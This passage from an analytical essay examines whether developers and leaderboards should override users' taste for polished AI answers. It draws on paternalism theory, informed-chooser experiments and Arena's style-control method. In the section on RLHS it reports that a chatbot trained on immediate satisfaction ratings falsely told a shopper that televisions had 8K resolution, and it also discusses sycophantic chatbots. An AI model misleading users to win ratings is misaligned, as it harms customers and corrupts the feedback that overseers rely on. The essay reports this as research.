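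The evaluator comes closer to epistemic paternalism if it publishes only the adjusted ranking because it thinks readers would misuse the raw one. Publishing both rankings removes that objection.

Making plainer answers the default is a nudge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that nudges are paternalistic in the ordinary sense, since they need not interfere with anyone's liberty. It argues that Thaler and Sunstein could just as well use the word "benevolence" when they call nudges paternalistic. This argument is weaker when the default is harder to change. Koralus observes that people who never look at a pension form get their choice back only by spending time and attention on it. If a user has to ask for headings again in every conversation, the default has some of the same effect as removing the option.

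Whether withdrawing a feature is paternalistic depends heavily on the company's reason. Suppose a company drops an affectionate style of conversation. The decision is not paternalistic if the company found the style expensive to maintain, feared lawsuits, or worried about harm to people other than the user. If the company believes that users are becoming dependent and acts only for their sake, it meets the third condition. Whether it meets the first is open to dispute, because customers can go elsewhere and have usually agreed to terms that let the company change its product. Still, someone who has used that style daily for a year has lost something that competitors may not offer.

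All these users lose the same thing, and some would rather lose it because a company cared about them than because it was saving money. So showing that a decision wasn't paternalistic doesn't justify it. Companies also have an incentive to present cost-cutting as care, so their stated reason is weak evidence of the real one.

If a government banned a manipulative style of conversation, it would restrict developers to protect users. Philosophers call this impure paternalism because it restricts people other than those it protects. The standard example is a ban on making cigarettes.

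### Whose judgement should count?

| Who | What they know best | What they stand to gain | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | What they wanted, and how easy the answer was to use | A better answer | Nobody, for their own answers |
| Subject experts | Whether the content is correct | Fees and professional standing | Whoever hires them, and their profession |
| Evaluators | How models compare over many answers | Revenue, often from developers, and a reputation for accuracy | Paying customers and readers |
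| Developers | How users behave under different defaults, and what each costs | Subscriptions, lower running costs and fewer lawsuits | Shareholders, customers and courts |
| Regulators | Complaints and harms across companies | Political credit, and less blame when things go wrong | Legislatures, courts and voters |

A doctor can check an explanation of a headache but can't tell whether headings made it easier for a frightened patient to follow. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) describes Hayek's 1945 argument that markets use prices to pool knowledge scattered among many people, which no central planner could collect. Knowledge about which layout suits whom is also scattered. But polish has no separate price, so a developer has to look for that knowledge in settings, requests and complaints.

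Developers have the most complete information, but also the most conflicted interests. A company can profit from satisfying users' taste for polish, because pleasing answers keep subscribers, or from overriding it, because shorter answers save computing time.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, object that a few developers and researchers usually set the norms for everyone. They describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which models learn from feedback given by typically fewer than 100 people, who follow the developers' guidelines. They note that one user may want behaviour that another considers a bias. They propose letting individuals direct the feedback that shapes their own model.

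Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation requires effort from users, and can reinforce their biases or lead a system to profile them. They also don't claim that people would, on reflection, endorse what a personalised model learns to give them. They therefore recommend that users choose within bounds that depend on the risk.

Much of the disagreement over authority eases if one asks who should decide each particular question. Experts have the better claim to decide whether an answer is right, and users to decide whether they want it in a table. An evaluator can decide what its own ranking measures, provided it discloses this. The question is harder when the same feature affects both accuracy and enjoyment, as when a confident tone makes a doubtful answer more pleasant to read. In such cases nobody has all the relevant knowledge, and the developer, who must decide in practice,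 has a financial interest in the outcome.

### What people do when they can override others

People in authority may also simply prefer their own taste. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism*, tested this with money. They asked 303 people in Cologne, whom they called choice architects, to decide which options a later participant could choose from. One menu looked like this:

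- nothing today and 15 euros in six months,
- 2 euros today and 12 euros in six months,
- 4 euros today and 2 euros in six months.

The experimenters ruled out the usual innocent explanations for restricting someone's choices. Choice architects gained nothing from their decisions about others. They could write a message to the other person or attach a warning to any option, so they didn't have to remove an option to express disapproval. The other participants ranked all three options before learning which were available, so a restriction couldn't spare them effort or temptation.

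Even so, the architects removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. About 38 per cent of them never removed anything. When they did restrict the menu, they thought the smaller menu was better for the other person 65 per cent of the time and worse about a quarter of the time, so most restrictions were probably well meant.

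The restrictions also reflected the architects' own tastes. Among architects who restricted at all, the most patient let others take about 1 euro less on the day than the least patient did, where the largest possible difference was about 5 euros. If architects had been protecting others from weaknesses they recognised in themselves, we would expect the impatient ones to set the stricter limits. But architects did take some account of what others wanted, as they were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and often regretful than with people who were happily impatient.

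Many of the choice architects who restricted other people's options also misjudged those people. On average they expected 19 per cent of unrestricted people to take the least patient option, when about 8 per cent did. Ambuehl and colleagues treat that gap with caution, because people tend to spread their estimates too evenly when they guess percentages. They put more weight on the architects' tendency to expect others to choose as they themselves would. Among architects who imposed limits, 29.5 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. Telling architects how people actually chose did not remove the bias.

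Ambuehl and colleagues found a similar pattern in opinions about real policies. They asked participants living in Germany about taxes they wouldn't have to pay in Switzerland. Smokers were less keen on higher tobacco taxes than non-smokers were, and frequent binge drinkers were less keen on higher alcohol taxes.

An evaluator who dislikes emojis could easily make the same mistake, treating a personal dislike as a fact about what is good for readers and overestimating how many readers share it. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, because its participants were students with no special knowledge deciding about delayed payments, whereas a professional evaluator may have seen thousands of wrong answers with polished formatting. But removing the evaluator's financial interest alone would not solve the problem, since the architects had no such interest either.

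People also judge steering by whether they like its direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum (2015), in which people on the political left mostly supported a nudge when the example served a liberal cause and opposed it when the example served a conservative one. People on the right did the opposite. Complaints that a developer is manipulating users may therefore partly reflect which style the complainers prefer.

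Mihale-Wilson's *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (2025) reports a field study in which 305 participants responded to AI assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even though they didn't always see such actions as reducing their autonomy. Their objection therefore can't rest only on a feeling of lost control.

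Although the scenarios were about what assistants do for people rather than how their answers look, the result seems to favour a default that users can change over a withdrawal made without asking them. It also suggests that a developer can't learn whether an override is acceptable just by asking users whether they feel less free, because people may object to it for other reasons.

### The conditions for an override

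Writers who allow some overriding attach conditions to it, but they don't agree on the list.

The most widely shared condition is that the person must be making an error by their own standard. Thaler and Sunstein include it when they ask for people to be better off as judged by themselves. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism has a similar condition, that the person isn't acting fully voluntarily. One may then supply information or point out a flaw in the person's reasoning, but must respect whatever they choose voluntarily afterwards. Strong paternalists reject the condition because they think people's ends can be mistaken too. Musgrave doesn't require it either, but he requires popular support instead.

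Many also require the stakes to be high. For a consequentialist, the harm an override prevents has to outweigh the harm it does, so there is more reason to remove reassuring language from advice about a lump than from film recommendations. Kantians reject this kind of weighing because they think a larger benefit doesn't permit us to ignore an adult's right to decide. The medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that doing good can sometimes justify restricting even autonomous actions. But according to the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, they defend only individual acts of this kind, not general policies. If so, their defence wouldn't cover a developer's rule about style, which applies to all users.

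Ease of opting out matters most to Thaler and Sunstein. In practice, it limits the harm when whoever overrides people's taste has misjudged them. Suppose that some of a company's 100 users would be 2 dollars a month better off with plain answers but don't realise it, while the rest would be 5 dollars a month better off with polished ones. Everyone has polished answers now, and the one-time bother of changing a setting is equivalent to losing 1 dollar. The table shows the total gain or loss in the first month.

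| Policy | If 70 are better off with plain answers | If only 30 are |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw polish completely | −$10 | −$290 |
| Plain default, and everyone who wants polish switches back | +$110 | −$10 |
| Plain default, but half of those who want polish don't find the setting | +$50 | −$150 |

In the first column the company is right about most of its users, but complete withdrawal still does slightly more harm than good, because the minority loses more than the majority gains. In the second column it is wrong about most of them, and an easy switch reduces the loss from 290 dollars to 10. A switch that half of them can't find saves much less. The philosopher Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2012), would not insist on a switch, since people can use it to repeat their mistake. Her argument is serious for cigarettes but much weaker for formatting, where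 whoever overrides people's taste is less likely to know who is mistaken.

Sunstein also says that officials who change a default must disclose it and should avoid manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a public announcement alone would satisfy the minimum version of his rule, even for subliminal messages. A line in a company's release notes might also satisfy it for a change of style, even if most users never hear about the change. A notice beside the answer, with the setting next to it, would be better. Disclosure need not make a default less effective. In a study of end-of-life care, a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect.

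Epistemic paternalism is hard to reconcile with full disclosure. A judge who keeps evidence from jurors, for example, can't tell them what it is, but can still be open about the rule that excludes it. Similarly, an evaluator can be open about hiding the models' names from voters.

The last condition concerns the overrider's interests. Sunstein rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as helping powerful private groups. Read strictly, this would bar a developer from any change of style that raises its profits, even one that users would welcome. A consequentialist would accept a profitable override if it left users better off. The developer's own report of that benefit would not be enough, but the developer could let outsiders run the randomised test of who switches styles and publish the results.

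## Experiments on whether informed people keep the same taste

Most writers who would ever allow overriding people's taste want evidence that those people are making an error by their own standards. To find such evidence, the informed-chooser test compares ordinary choices with those of people who know more, or of the same people after they learn more. If people who know more stop paying for a feature, part of its appeal to everyone else was a mistaken belief, but if they keep paying for it, the test provides no evidence of error.

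*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) models a shopper choosing between a national brand and a shop's own version. Let p be the brand's extra price, v the extra value the shopper thinks it has, and v* the extra value it really has for them. The shopper buys the brand if v is at least p. If v* is less than p, that purchase is a mistake, and the shopper loses p − v*.

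The same calculation applies to the user in the earlier example, who would pay 5.17 dollars for polish. Of that, 1 dollar is for taste and the rest is because they think polished answers are more often sound. If polished answers are no more likely to be sound, v is 5.17 and v* is 1.

| Extra cost of the polished answer | Uninformed user | Informed user | What the information saves |
|---|---|---|---|
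| $0.50 | Takes it | Takes it | Nothing |
| $3.00 | Takes it | Refuses it | $2.00 |
| $6.00 | Refuses it | Refuses it | Nothing |

The user holds the same false belief in every row, but it does harm only in the middle one. Chatbots seldom charge for polish, so what users give up for it is usually accuracy or time. When two answers are equally sound, users lose nothing by choosing the polished one, and an informed voter who likes headings will still vote for it. A test that uses preference votes therefore has to compare a polished answer with a plain one that is better in some other way.

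### What pharmacists buy

In 2013, 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29 on the website of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, and 100 of CVS's own cost $1.99. The dose, directions and active ingredient were the same. Some people who pay three times as much for Bayer may find the familiar name comforting, and others may think Bayer is the better drug.

To tell these apart, Bronnenberg and colleagues used the shopping records of about 125,000 American households that scanned their purchases between 2004 and 2011. They also surveyed the households about their jobs and what they knew. They asked people to pick the active ingredient of each of five well-known headache brands from a list. The average person got 59 per cent right, pharmacists 89 per cent and physicians 90 per cent.

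National brands made up 26 per cent of the headache pills that the average household bought, but 9 per cent in households where the main shopper was a pharmacist. The 9 per cent figure probably overstates pharmacists' taste for brands, because shops sometimes run out of their own version and other family members do some of the shopping.

Pharmacists differ from other people in more than their knowledge of pills, so the researchers compared people with similar incomes who shopped in the same chain, region and quarter of the year. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy own-brand pills. They weren't just thriftier, because health care workers were no more likely than others to buy own-brand salt or sugar, though chefs were. Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and thought own brands were as safe as name brands, education and occupation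 made almost no further difference, as one would expect if knowledge explained the gap.

| Products | Informed group | How they differed from other shoppers | Estimated gain if everyone were as informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache remedies | Pharmacists | 9% national brands, against 26% | 4% of spending |
| Salt, sugar and baking soda | Chefs | 23% national brands, against 40% | A few per cent |
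| Health products, 50 categories | Pharmacists and physicians | About a quarter less likely to buy the national brand | Smaller than for headache remedies in most |
| Food and drink, 241 categories | Chefs | About 2% less likely to buy the national brand | Under 1% outside the pantry staples |

Americans were spending about $2.9 billion a year on these headache remedies, so the estimated gain is roughly $115 million. The estimate assumes that prices stay the same and depends on a model of how shops and manufacturers set them. The gain is small compared with the price gap, partly because most people were already buying the cheaper pills. The national brands would lose half their profits on headache remedies.

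For most kinds of food, by contrast, chefs paid for brands about as often as everyone else did, so the test gives no reason to call that taste a mistake. The same method, applied to the same shoppers, found a large error about painkillers but hardly any about most groceries. The appeal of polished AI answers may well vary in a similar way. Much of it could be error when someone asks for medical advice, but hardly any when they ask for a birthday poem.

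### When experts want something different

The method assumes that the brand has the same true value for informed and uninformed people. This is reasonable for aspirin, since pharmacists' headaches are much like other people's. Bronnenberg and colleagues also found that knowledgeable shoppers had no unusual preference for, say, tablets over caplets, which makes it more likely that they resembled other shoppers in unmeasured ways too. If experts cared more about quality, and national brands were better, the comparison would understate uninformed shoppers' error.

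The assumption seems to fail for wine. *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which 506 members of wine clubs tasted 523 wines without knowing the prices. Experts enjoyed the more expensive wines more, but everyone else enjoyed them slightly less. Someone who treated the experts as informed choosers would therefore steer ordinary drinkers towards wines that cost more and that they enjoy slightly less.

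Experts need headings less than newcomers do, so in this respect a taste for polish is more like a taste for wine than a taste for branded aspirin. If 60 per cent of patients but 40 per cent of doctors prefer the formatted version of the same explanation of a headache, the gap could come from patients' mistakes, their greater need for guidance, or both. Experts' choices are therefore a good guide to what informed users would want on accuracy, but a poor one on layout. The expert check of Arena's votes, for instance, is evidence that voters missed factual errors, but not that they liked headings too much.

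Testing the same person twice avoids most of this difficulty, provided that between the tests the experimenter tells them only which answer was right. Teaching them the whole subject would also remove their need for the headings.

### When belief changes the experience

Informing the same person can also be a flawed test, because the belief may have been part of what they enjoyed. For example, in a 2008 brain-scanning experiment that Werner and colleagues describe, 20 people rated the same wines as more pleasant when told a higher price. When they tasted the wines without knowing the prices, they did not prefer the more expensive ones.

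Werner and colleagues tested the effect of price labels outside the laboratory, with 140 visitors to a public evening at the University of Basel. The visitors tasted three Italian red wines that cost 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs, and liked them about equally when they didn't know the prices. When a label raised the price of the cheapest wine to 40 francs, its average pleasantness rating rose from 2.53 to 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 6. Labelling the most expensive wine at 16 francs made no clear difference. The rise is weak evidence by itself because the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for the number.

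Other experiments differ on whether high prices raise ratings or low prices lower them. In *How context alters value*, a brain-scanning study from 2017, people gave an average rating of 5.21 to wine marked at 18 euros and 4.19 to the same wine marked at 3 euros. When they tasted it blind a week later, they gave it 5.03, so the low price had lowered the rating far more than the high price had raised it. Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, found the same pattern with 5-dollar and 50-dollar tags in a small pilot without deception. But Almenberg and Dreber (2011) got a result closer to the Basel one. Telling people about a high price before they tasted raised ratings, though only among women, and telling them about a low price did not lower ratings.

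*Pricey therefore good* (2023) is the largest test and casts the most doubt on whether price changes people's experience of a product. It reports six studies with 2,842 participants, mostly using products that earlier researchers had neglected. In all six, people expected more from a product when they thought it cost more. Once they had tried it, the price had no consistent effect on how much they liked it or how good they thought it was. Together, these experiments suggest that a price tag reliably changes people's expectations but only sometimes changes their experience.

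*Placebo effects of marketing actions* (Shiv, Carmon and Ariely, 2005) claims that price can change how well a product works. It reports that people who bought an energy drink at a discount solved fewer puzzles than people who paid full price for the same drink. The six later studies measured liking and perceived quality, so they don't test this result directly, but they are a reason to replicate it before relying on it.

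If polish worked like a price tag, the informed-chooser test could count a loss as a gain. Suppose the user who pays 3 dollars extra for a polished answer, thinking it is worth 5.17, really gets 5.17 dollars' worth of enjoyment from that belief. Correcting the belief would then cost them 2.17 dollars instead of saving them 2. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle cases like this, and that branded drugs are known to have placebo effects.

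The objection has limited force for AI answers. Believing that a neat answer is correct doesn't make two baking pans the same size, so most of the 4.17 dollars the user pays for soundness can't be a placebo. The comfort a frightened patient takes from a tidy, confident explanation might be a placebo, and a warning about polish could reduce that comfort. The warning might still be worth giving if such explanations are often wrong.

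### What happens when AI users learn more

Besides the experiments on flattery and warmth described earlier, seven studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to the informed-chooser test for AI. None isolates polish by showing people the same content in plain and polished versions and then giving them more information. Two measured length or formatting, among other things, and the other five studied related subjects such as false sales claims, flattery or choices between lotteries.

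A direct test would give people a polished answer with an error and a plain answer without one, record their votes, point out the error and ask them to vote again. Surge AI's re-reading of Arena votes is similar, but the second votes came from Surge's reviewers, not the original voters.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran the study most closely related to polish, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They gave 126 people step-by-step plans, written by language models, for solving 300 maths and trivia questions. For each question, people picked which of two plans they thought would help them solve it more quickly and accurately. The researchers then gave them one of the two at random, along with a calculator or a web search, and recorded whether they got the answer and how long they took. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

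A good solver can succeed with a bad plan, so the researchers had to separate the plan from the person using it. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and the difficulty of each question with a given plan. In outline,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates stronger solvers from weaker ones. With γ = 1, someone whose skill is 1 has a 73 per cent chance if the difficulty is 0 and a 50 per cent chance if it is 1. If two plans for the same question have those difficulties, the first helps more. The researchers treated solving time in a similar way and combined the two.

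People's preferences were a poor guide to which plan helped. Balepur and colleagues also tested seven AI judges and an AI agent that carried out the plans itself. The people, the agent and every judge picked the more helpful plan less than 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. People also did about equally well with the plans they had picked and the plans they had rejected, which counts against the consumer-sovereignty argument that each person knows which plan suits them, even if people disagree.

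People tended to prefer shorter plans and plans that repeated more of the question's wording, though these plans did not help them more. The researchers read the 129 cases in which people had preferred the less helpful plan and concluded that people had missed flaws, been misled by steps that looked good, or avoided unfamiliar methods.

These are errors by the users' own standard, because the users were predicting which plan would help them, not saying which they enjoyed reading. The errors did them little harm, since the plans they liked were about as good as the others. The greater danger is that a developer who trains on such votes will get plans that look helpful but are no better. The AI judges also scored the plans that people preferred above the plans that helped them.

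The plans differed in their number of steps, detail and strategy as well as their length, so this isn't a clean test of length. People here preferred shorter plans, while voters on general questions tend to pick the longer answer. People may want less text when they are about to carry out the instructions themselves under time pressure.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* why immediate ratings can mislead even when the rater is sincere. After talking to a shopping chatbot, a customer rates it partly by predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic. To correct this, the researchers show raters a likely outcome before they rate. A model produces that outcome without taking the chatbot's claims as evidence.

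They gave each purchase a true score based on what the customer needed. A product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.8. When the researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7b, on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the true score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, this model said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. A model trained on ratings given after the outcome said that none did, and its true score ended above zero.

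In most of these experiments, another language model played the customer and gave the ratings, so they are weak evidence about human taste. The researchers do report that, in an online study with real people, the chatbots trained on hindsight led to both better purchases and higher satisfaction. But training mainly changed what the chatbots claimed, so the case is more like the wrong answer about cake pans than a dispute over bullet points.

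Real users also change their minds. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to rate their own conversations with language models and to rate them again later. They gave both ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Trust ratings changed most clearly. In interviews, some people said they had revised a rating after running the code, trying the advice, or checking the answer against websites, other models or other people. Others did so when a reminder made them recall the situation in which they had asked.

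The first two reasons fit the informed-chooser test well, because the person learned something about the answer. The reminder is harder to interpret. It may return someone to the frame of mind they were in when they asked, without telling them anything new, and neither rating is then obviously the right one. People who return to rate an old conversation may also be unusual, since users gave a second rating for only 39 per cent of the conversations. The study shows that a site could collect later ratings of real answers, and that some would come from users who had seen the results.

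People who have tried the alternatives don't always choose the more sober one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

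The reasons people gave make it hard to call this a simple mistake. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. So people seem to have known roughly what each chatbot was good for, and more than half wanted the one that made them feel understood.

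But the participants had tried each chatbot for only a short time, and the paper's other studies found that sycophantic AI makes talking to other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. So they knew what the chatbot was like to talk to, but not how it might affect them. The next step would be to tell people about those effects and let them choose again. The result also seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less enjoyable. One reason may be that their participants were making decisions about things like investments. Another may be that their ordinary chatbot was already flattering enough.

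### What people say against what they choose

If votes mislead, a developer could instead ask people what they value in an answer and follow that. This would respect users' own ideals and avoid the haste of voting. But people are often poor at describing what they like.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's explanations with the emails for which they preferred AI help. They often mentioned quality and personalisation, but neither predicted their choices. The paper suggests that people give reasons that sound professional, since it is easier to say that an email was urgent than that writing it was a chore. If so, people would probably also give flattering reasons in a survey about polish, since few would write that they want cheerful answers and tables because they don't feel like reading.

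In the ratings data behind *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people who said an attribute mattered to them gave higher ratings to models that other people saw as strong on it. But ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey didn't ask about, as with textual measures of the attributes it did ask about. Stated priorities may therefore help a developer choose between models but give little guidance on how long an answer should be.

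In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well people's written instructions and their earlier choices predict their new choices when money is at stake. The 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to make such choices for them, and finally made 13 new choices of a similar kind. The researchers gave one AI agent a person's earlier choices and another the same person's written instructions, and counted how often each agent predicted the new choices. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

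| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The choices' advantage of three percentage points is larger than it may seem, because an agent that knew nothing about the person was already right 65 per cent of the time. The written instructions added 6 points to that, and the choices added 9. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as the lotteries were not easy. The pattern was much the same when the researchers ran the agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

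The agent given a person's choices had the greatest advantage over the agent given their instructions when the person's preferences were hard to put into words. For example, some people prefer a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Standard theory rules this out because both chances have been divided by four, so people who want to explain it have to describe a special liking for certainty. Each additional pattern of this kind in a person's choices was associated with a 4.1-point fall in accuracy for the agent given instructions and a 2.6-point fall for the agent given choices.

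People also couldn't reliably tell which method suited them. When one of the two agents was better and people had to choose one to make their decisions, 56 per cent chose the better one, which is not clearly more than chance. So a developer can't rely on asking each user whether to go by their words or their behaviour.

These results count against replacing people's choices with their stated ideals. Suppose a developer trained its model on people's descriptions of a good answer instead of their votes. Unless polish is much easier to describe than a taste for risk, the descriptions would leave out things people care about, especially when their tastes are complicated. But the AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices, so words can convey most of the information. A developer could draft a description of someone's taste from their behaviour and let them correct it.

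The experiment does not show that votes are sound, because Ellis and Huang judged both agents by how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. If people had made the same mistake in both rounds, the agent that copied the mistake would have scored higher. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's words and choices differ, for example because of impatience, it may be unclear what they truly prefer.

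Their participants also had an advantage over Arena's voters because they could see all the relevant information, including the prizes, the odds and summary figures such as each lottery's average payment. Someone voting between two explanations of a headache can't see which one is right. The evidence for trusting people's choices over their stated principles comes from people who knew what they were choosing between, so it supports telling voters more before they vote rather than asking them for their principles.

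Some conflicts between users' words and behaviour will remain, and different models settle them differently. The two agents made different predictions for about a quarter of the new choices. In those cases, an agent given both the instructions and the earlier choices followed the prediction based on the instructions 67 per cent of the time if it ran on Claude, and 49 per cent of the time if it ran on GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang think this reflects differences in training. A user who asks for short answers but keeps rewarding long ones may therefore get short answers from one company's model and long ones from another's, without either company having asked which they wanted.

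## How a public leaderboard decided what to do with style

Arena gives each model one score for all users, so it can't adapt to each user's taste. In August 2024 it ranked GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in sixth place, although people who used both generally considered Claude better. The researchers who ran the site suspected that voters were rewarding GPT-4o-mini's presentation as well as its content, and introduced style control to separate the two.

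### How votes become a score

Arena's scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, written β. The chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. A lead of 0.1 in strength gives the stronger model 52.5 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 1 gives it 73 per cent. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, so a win over a strong rival raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. It then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a lead of 0.1 is about 17 points. Arena calculates a margin of error for each score and treats models as tied when their margins overlap, so two models can share sixth place.

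Style control adds the style of the two answers to the same equation:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz).

For each feature, such as length, z measures how far A's answer exceeds B's, and γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. Arena estimates every β and γ together and ranks the models by β alone.

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. (Arena then rescales these figures, a step that the following example leaves out.)

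Suppose the length coefficient γ is 1 and model A's strength is 0.1 below model B's. If A answers a question in 500 tokens and B in 300, the length difference as a share of total tokens, z, is 200/800, or 0.25. A's chance of winning is σ(−0.1 + 0.25) = σ(0.15), or 53.7 per cent. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.1), or 47.5 per cent. If A's answers are usually this much longer than B's, an ordinary ranking puts A about 26 points ahead, while a style-controlled ranking puts B about 17 points ahead.

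The computer can tell A's strength from its length only because the lengths vary from one question to the next.

| A's answer | B's answer | z | A's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 300 tokens | 0.25 | 53.7% |
| 400 tokens | 400 tokens | 0 | 47.5% |
| 300 tokens | 500 tokens | −0.25 | 41.3% |

The 12-point rise from the bottom row to the top gives γ, and A's share when the lengths match gives the gap in strength. Arena estimates one γ from all the votes, so a model that always writes long answers loses an amount that depends mostly on how voters treated other models' answers.

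### Which models rose and fell

*Does style matter?* is the original version of the August 2024 post by Li and colleagues, published by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time. It reports that length had by far the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When the researchers left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Much of the apparent effect of formatting therefore came from longer answers tending to contain more of it.

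The table gives some models' places in the overall ranking, before and after each kind of adjustment.

| Model | Ordinary ranking | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

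The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout. On a separate list of hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, rose substantially, but it was sixth overall in LMSYS's own table both before and after, and it gained one place on the hard questions.

Gemini 1.5 Pro could rank eighth, tenth or thirteenth, depending on which features the researchers removed. Li and colleagues had acknowledged that this choice was partly a matter of interpretation.

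The leaderboard's team could take some comfort that the adjustment moved the ranking towards what people who used the models were saying, but this is a weak check. They had set out to explain why Claude ranked so low, and most people look less hard for faults in a correction that gives the answer they expected. A similar adjustment to the French ranking brought it no closer to the results of independent tests.

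### Removing length can remove useful detail

LMSYS described its analysis as observational, meaning the researchers studied the answers models gave and didn't vary the length themselves. They warned that a step-by-step explanation might make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Suppose that voters don't care about length but prefer maths answers that show the working, because they can check it. Showing the working lengthens an answer from 300 tokens to 500 and is worth 0.25 in the Bradley-Terry equation. Models C and D are otherwise equally good, but C shows its working in 60 per cent of its answers and D in 20 per cent.

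When only one model shows the working, that model wins 56.2 per cent of the votes. Otherwise the two split the votes evenly. C wins about 52.5 per cent overall, so an ordinary ranking puts it ahead, deservedly. But the votes also fit the style-control equation perfectly if γ is 1 and the two models are equally strong. Style control therefore ranks them as equals, although C shows the working, as voters want, three times as often.

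Now suppose instead that the extra 200 tokens are padding, and voters like it because it looks thorough. The lengths, the votes and the style-controlled ranking are all the same as before. This time the ranking is right, but Arena can't tell from the data which case it is dealing with.

Arena could settle the matter for formatting by removing the bold text and headings from a random half of answers, leaving the words alone, and seeing how the votes changed. Length is harder to test this way because someone has to decide which sentences are padding. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of both.

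In 2026 Arena turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the equation for each effect, just as it does for length. Hardly anyone would defend choosing an answer because it is on the left, since its position has nothing to do with its content. The preference for the same company is less clearly a bias, because such a model may fit better with what came before, and length is the hardest of the three to call a bias.

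### Friendliness and emojis

In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, labelled the tone of each chatbot's answers on the five-step scale, ignoring the user's messages. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them (make fun of them).

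Those users asked for the insults, so the tone is part of the content, not polish. Someone who asks for a birthday poem likewise wants the poem to be warm. The adjustment estimates one effect for each tone across all requests, so it treats a cheerful tax answer and a cheerful birthday poem alike. Controlling for tone only on factual questions would make more sense, but someone would then have to sort the questions.

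### The ranking that visitors see

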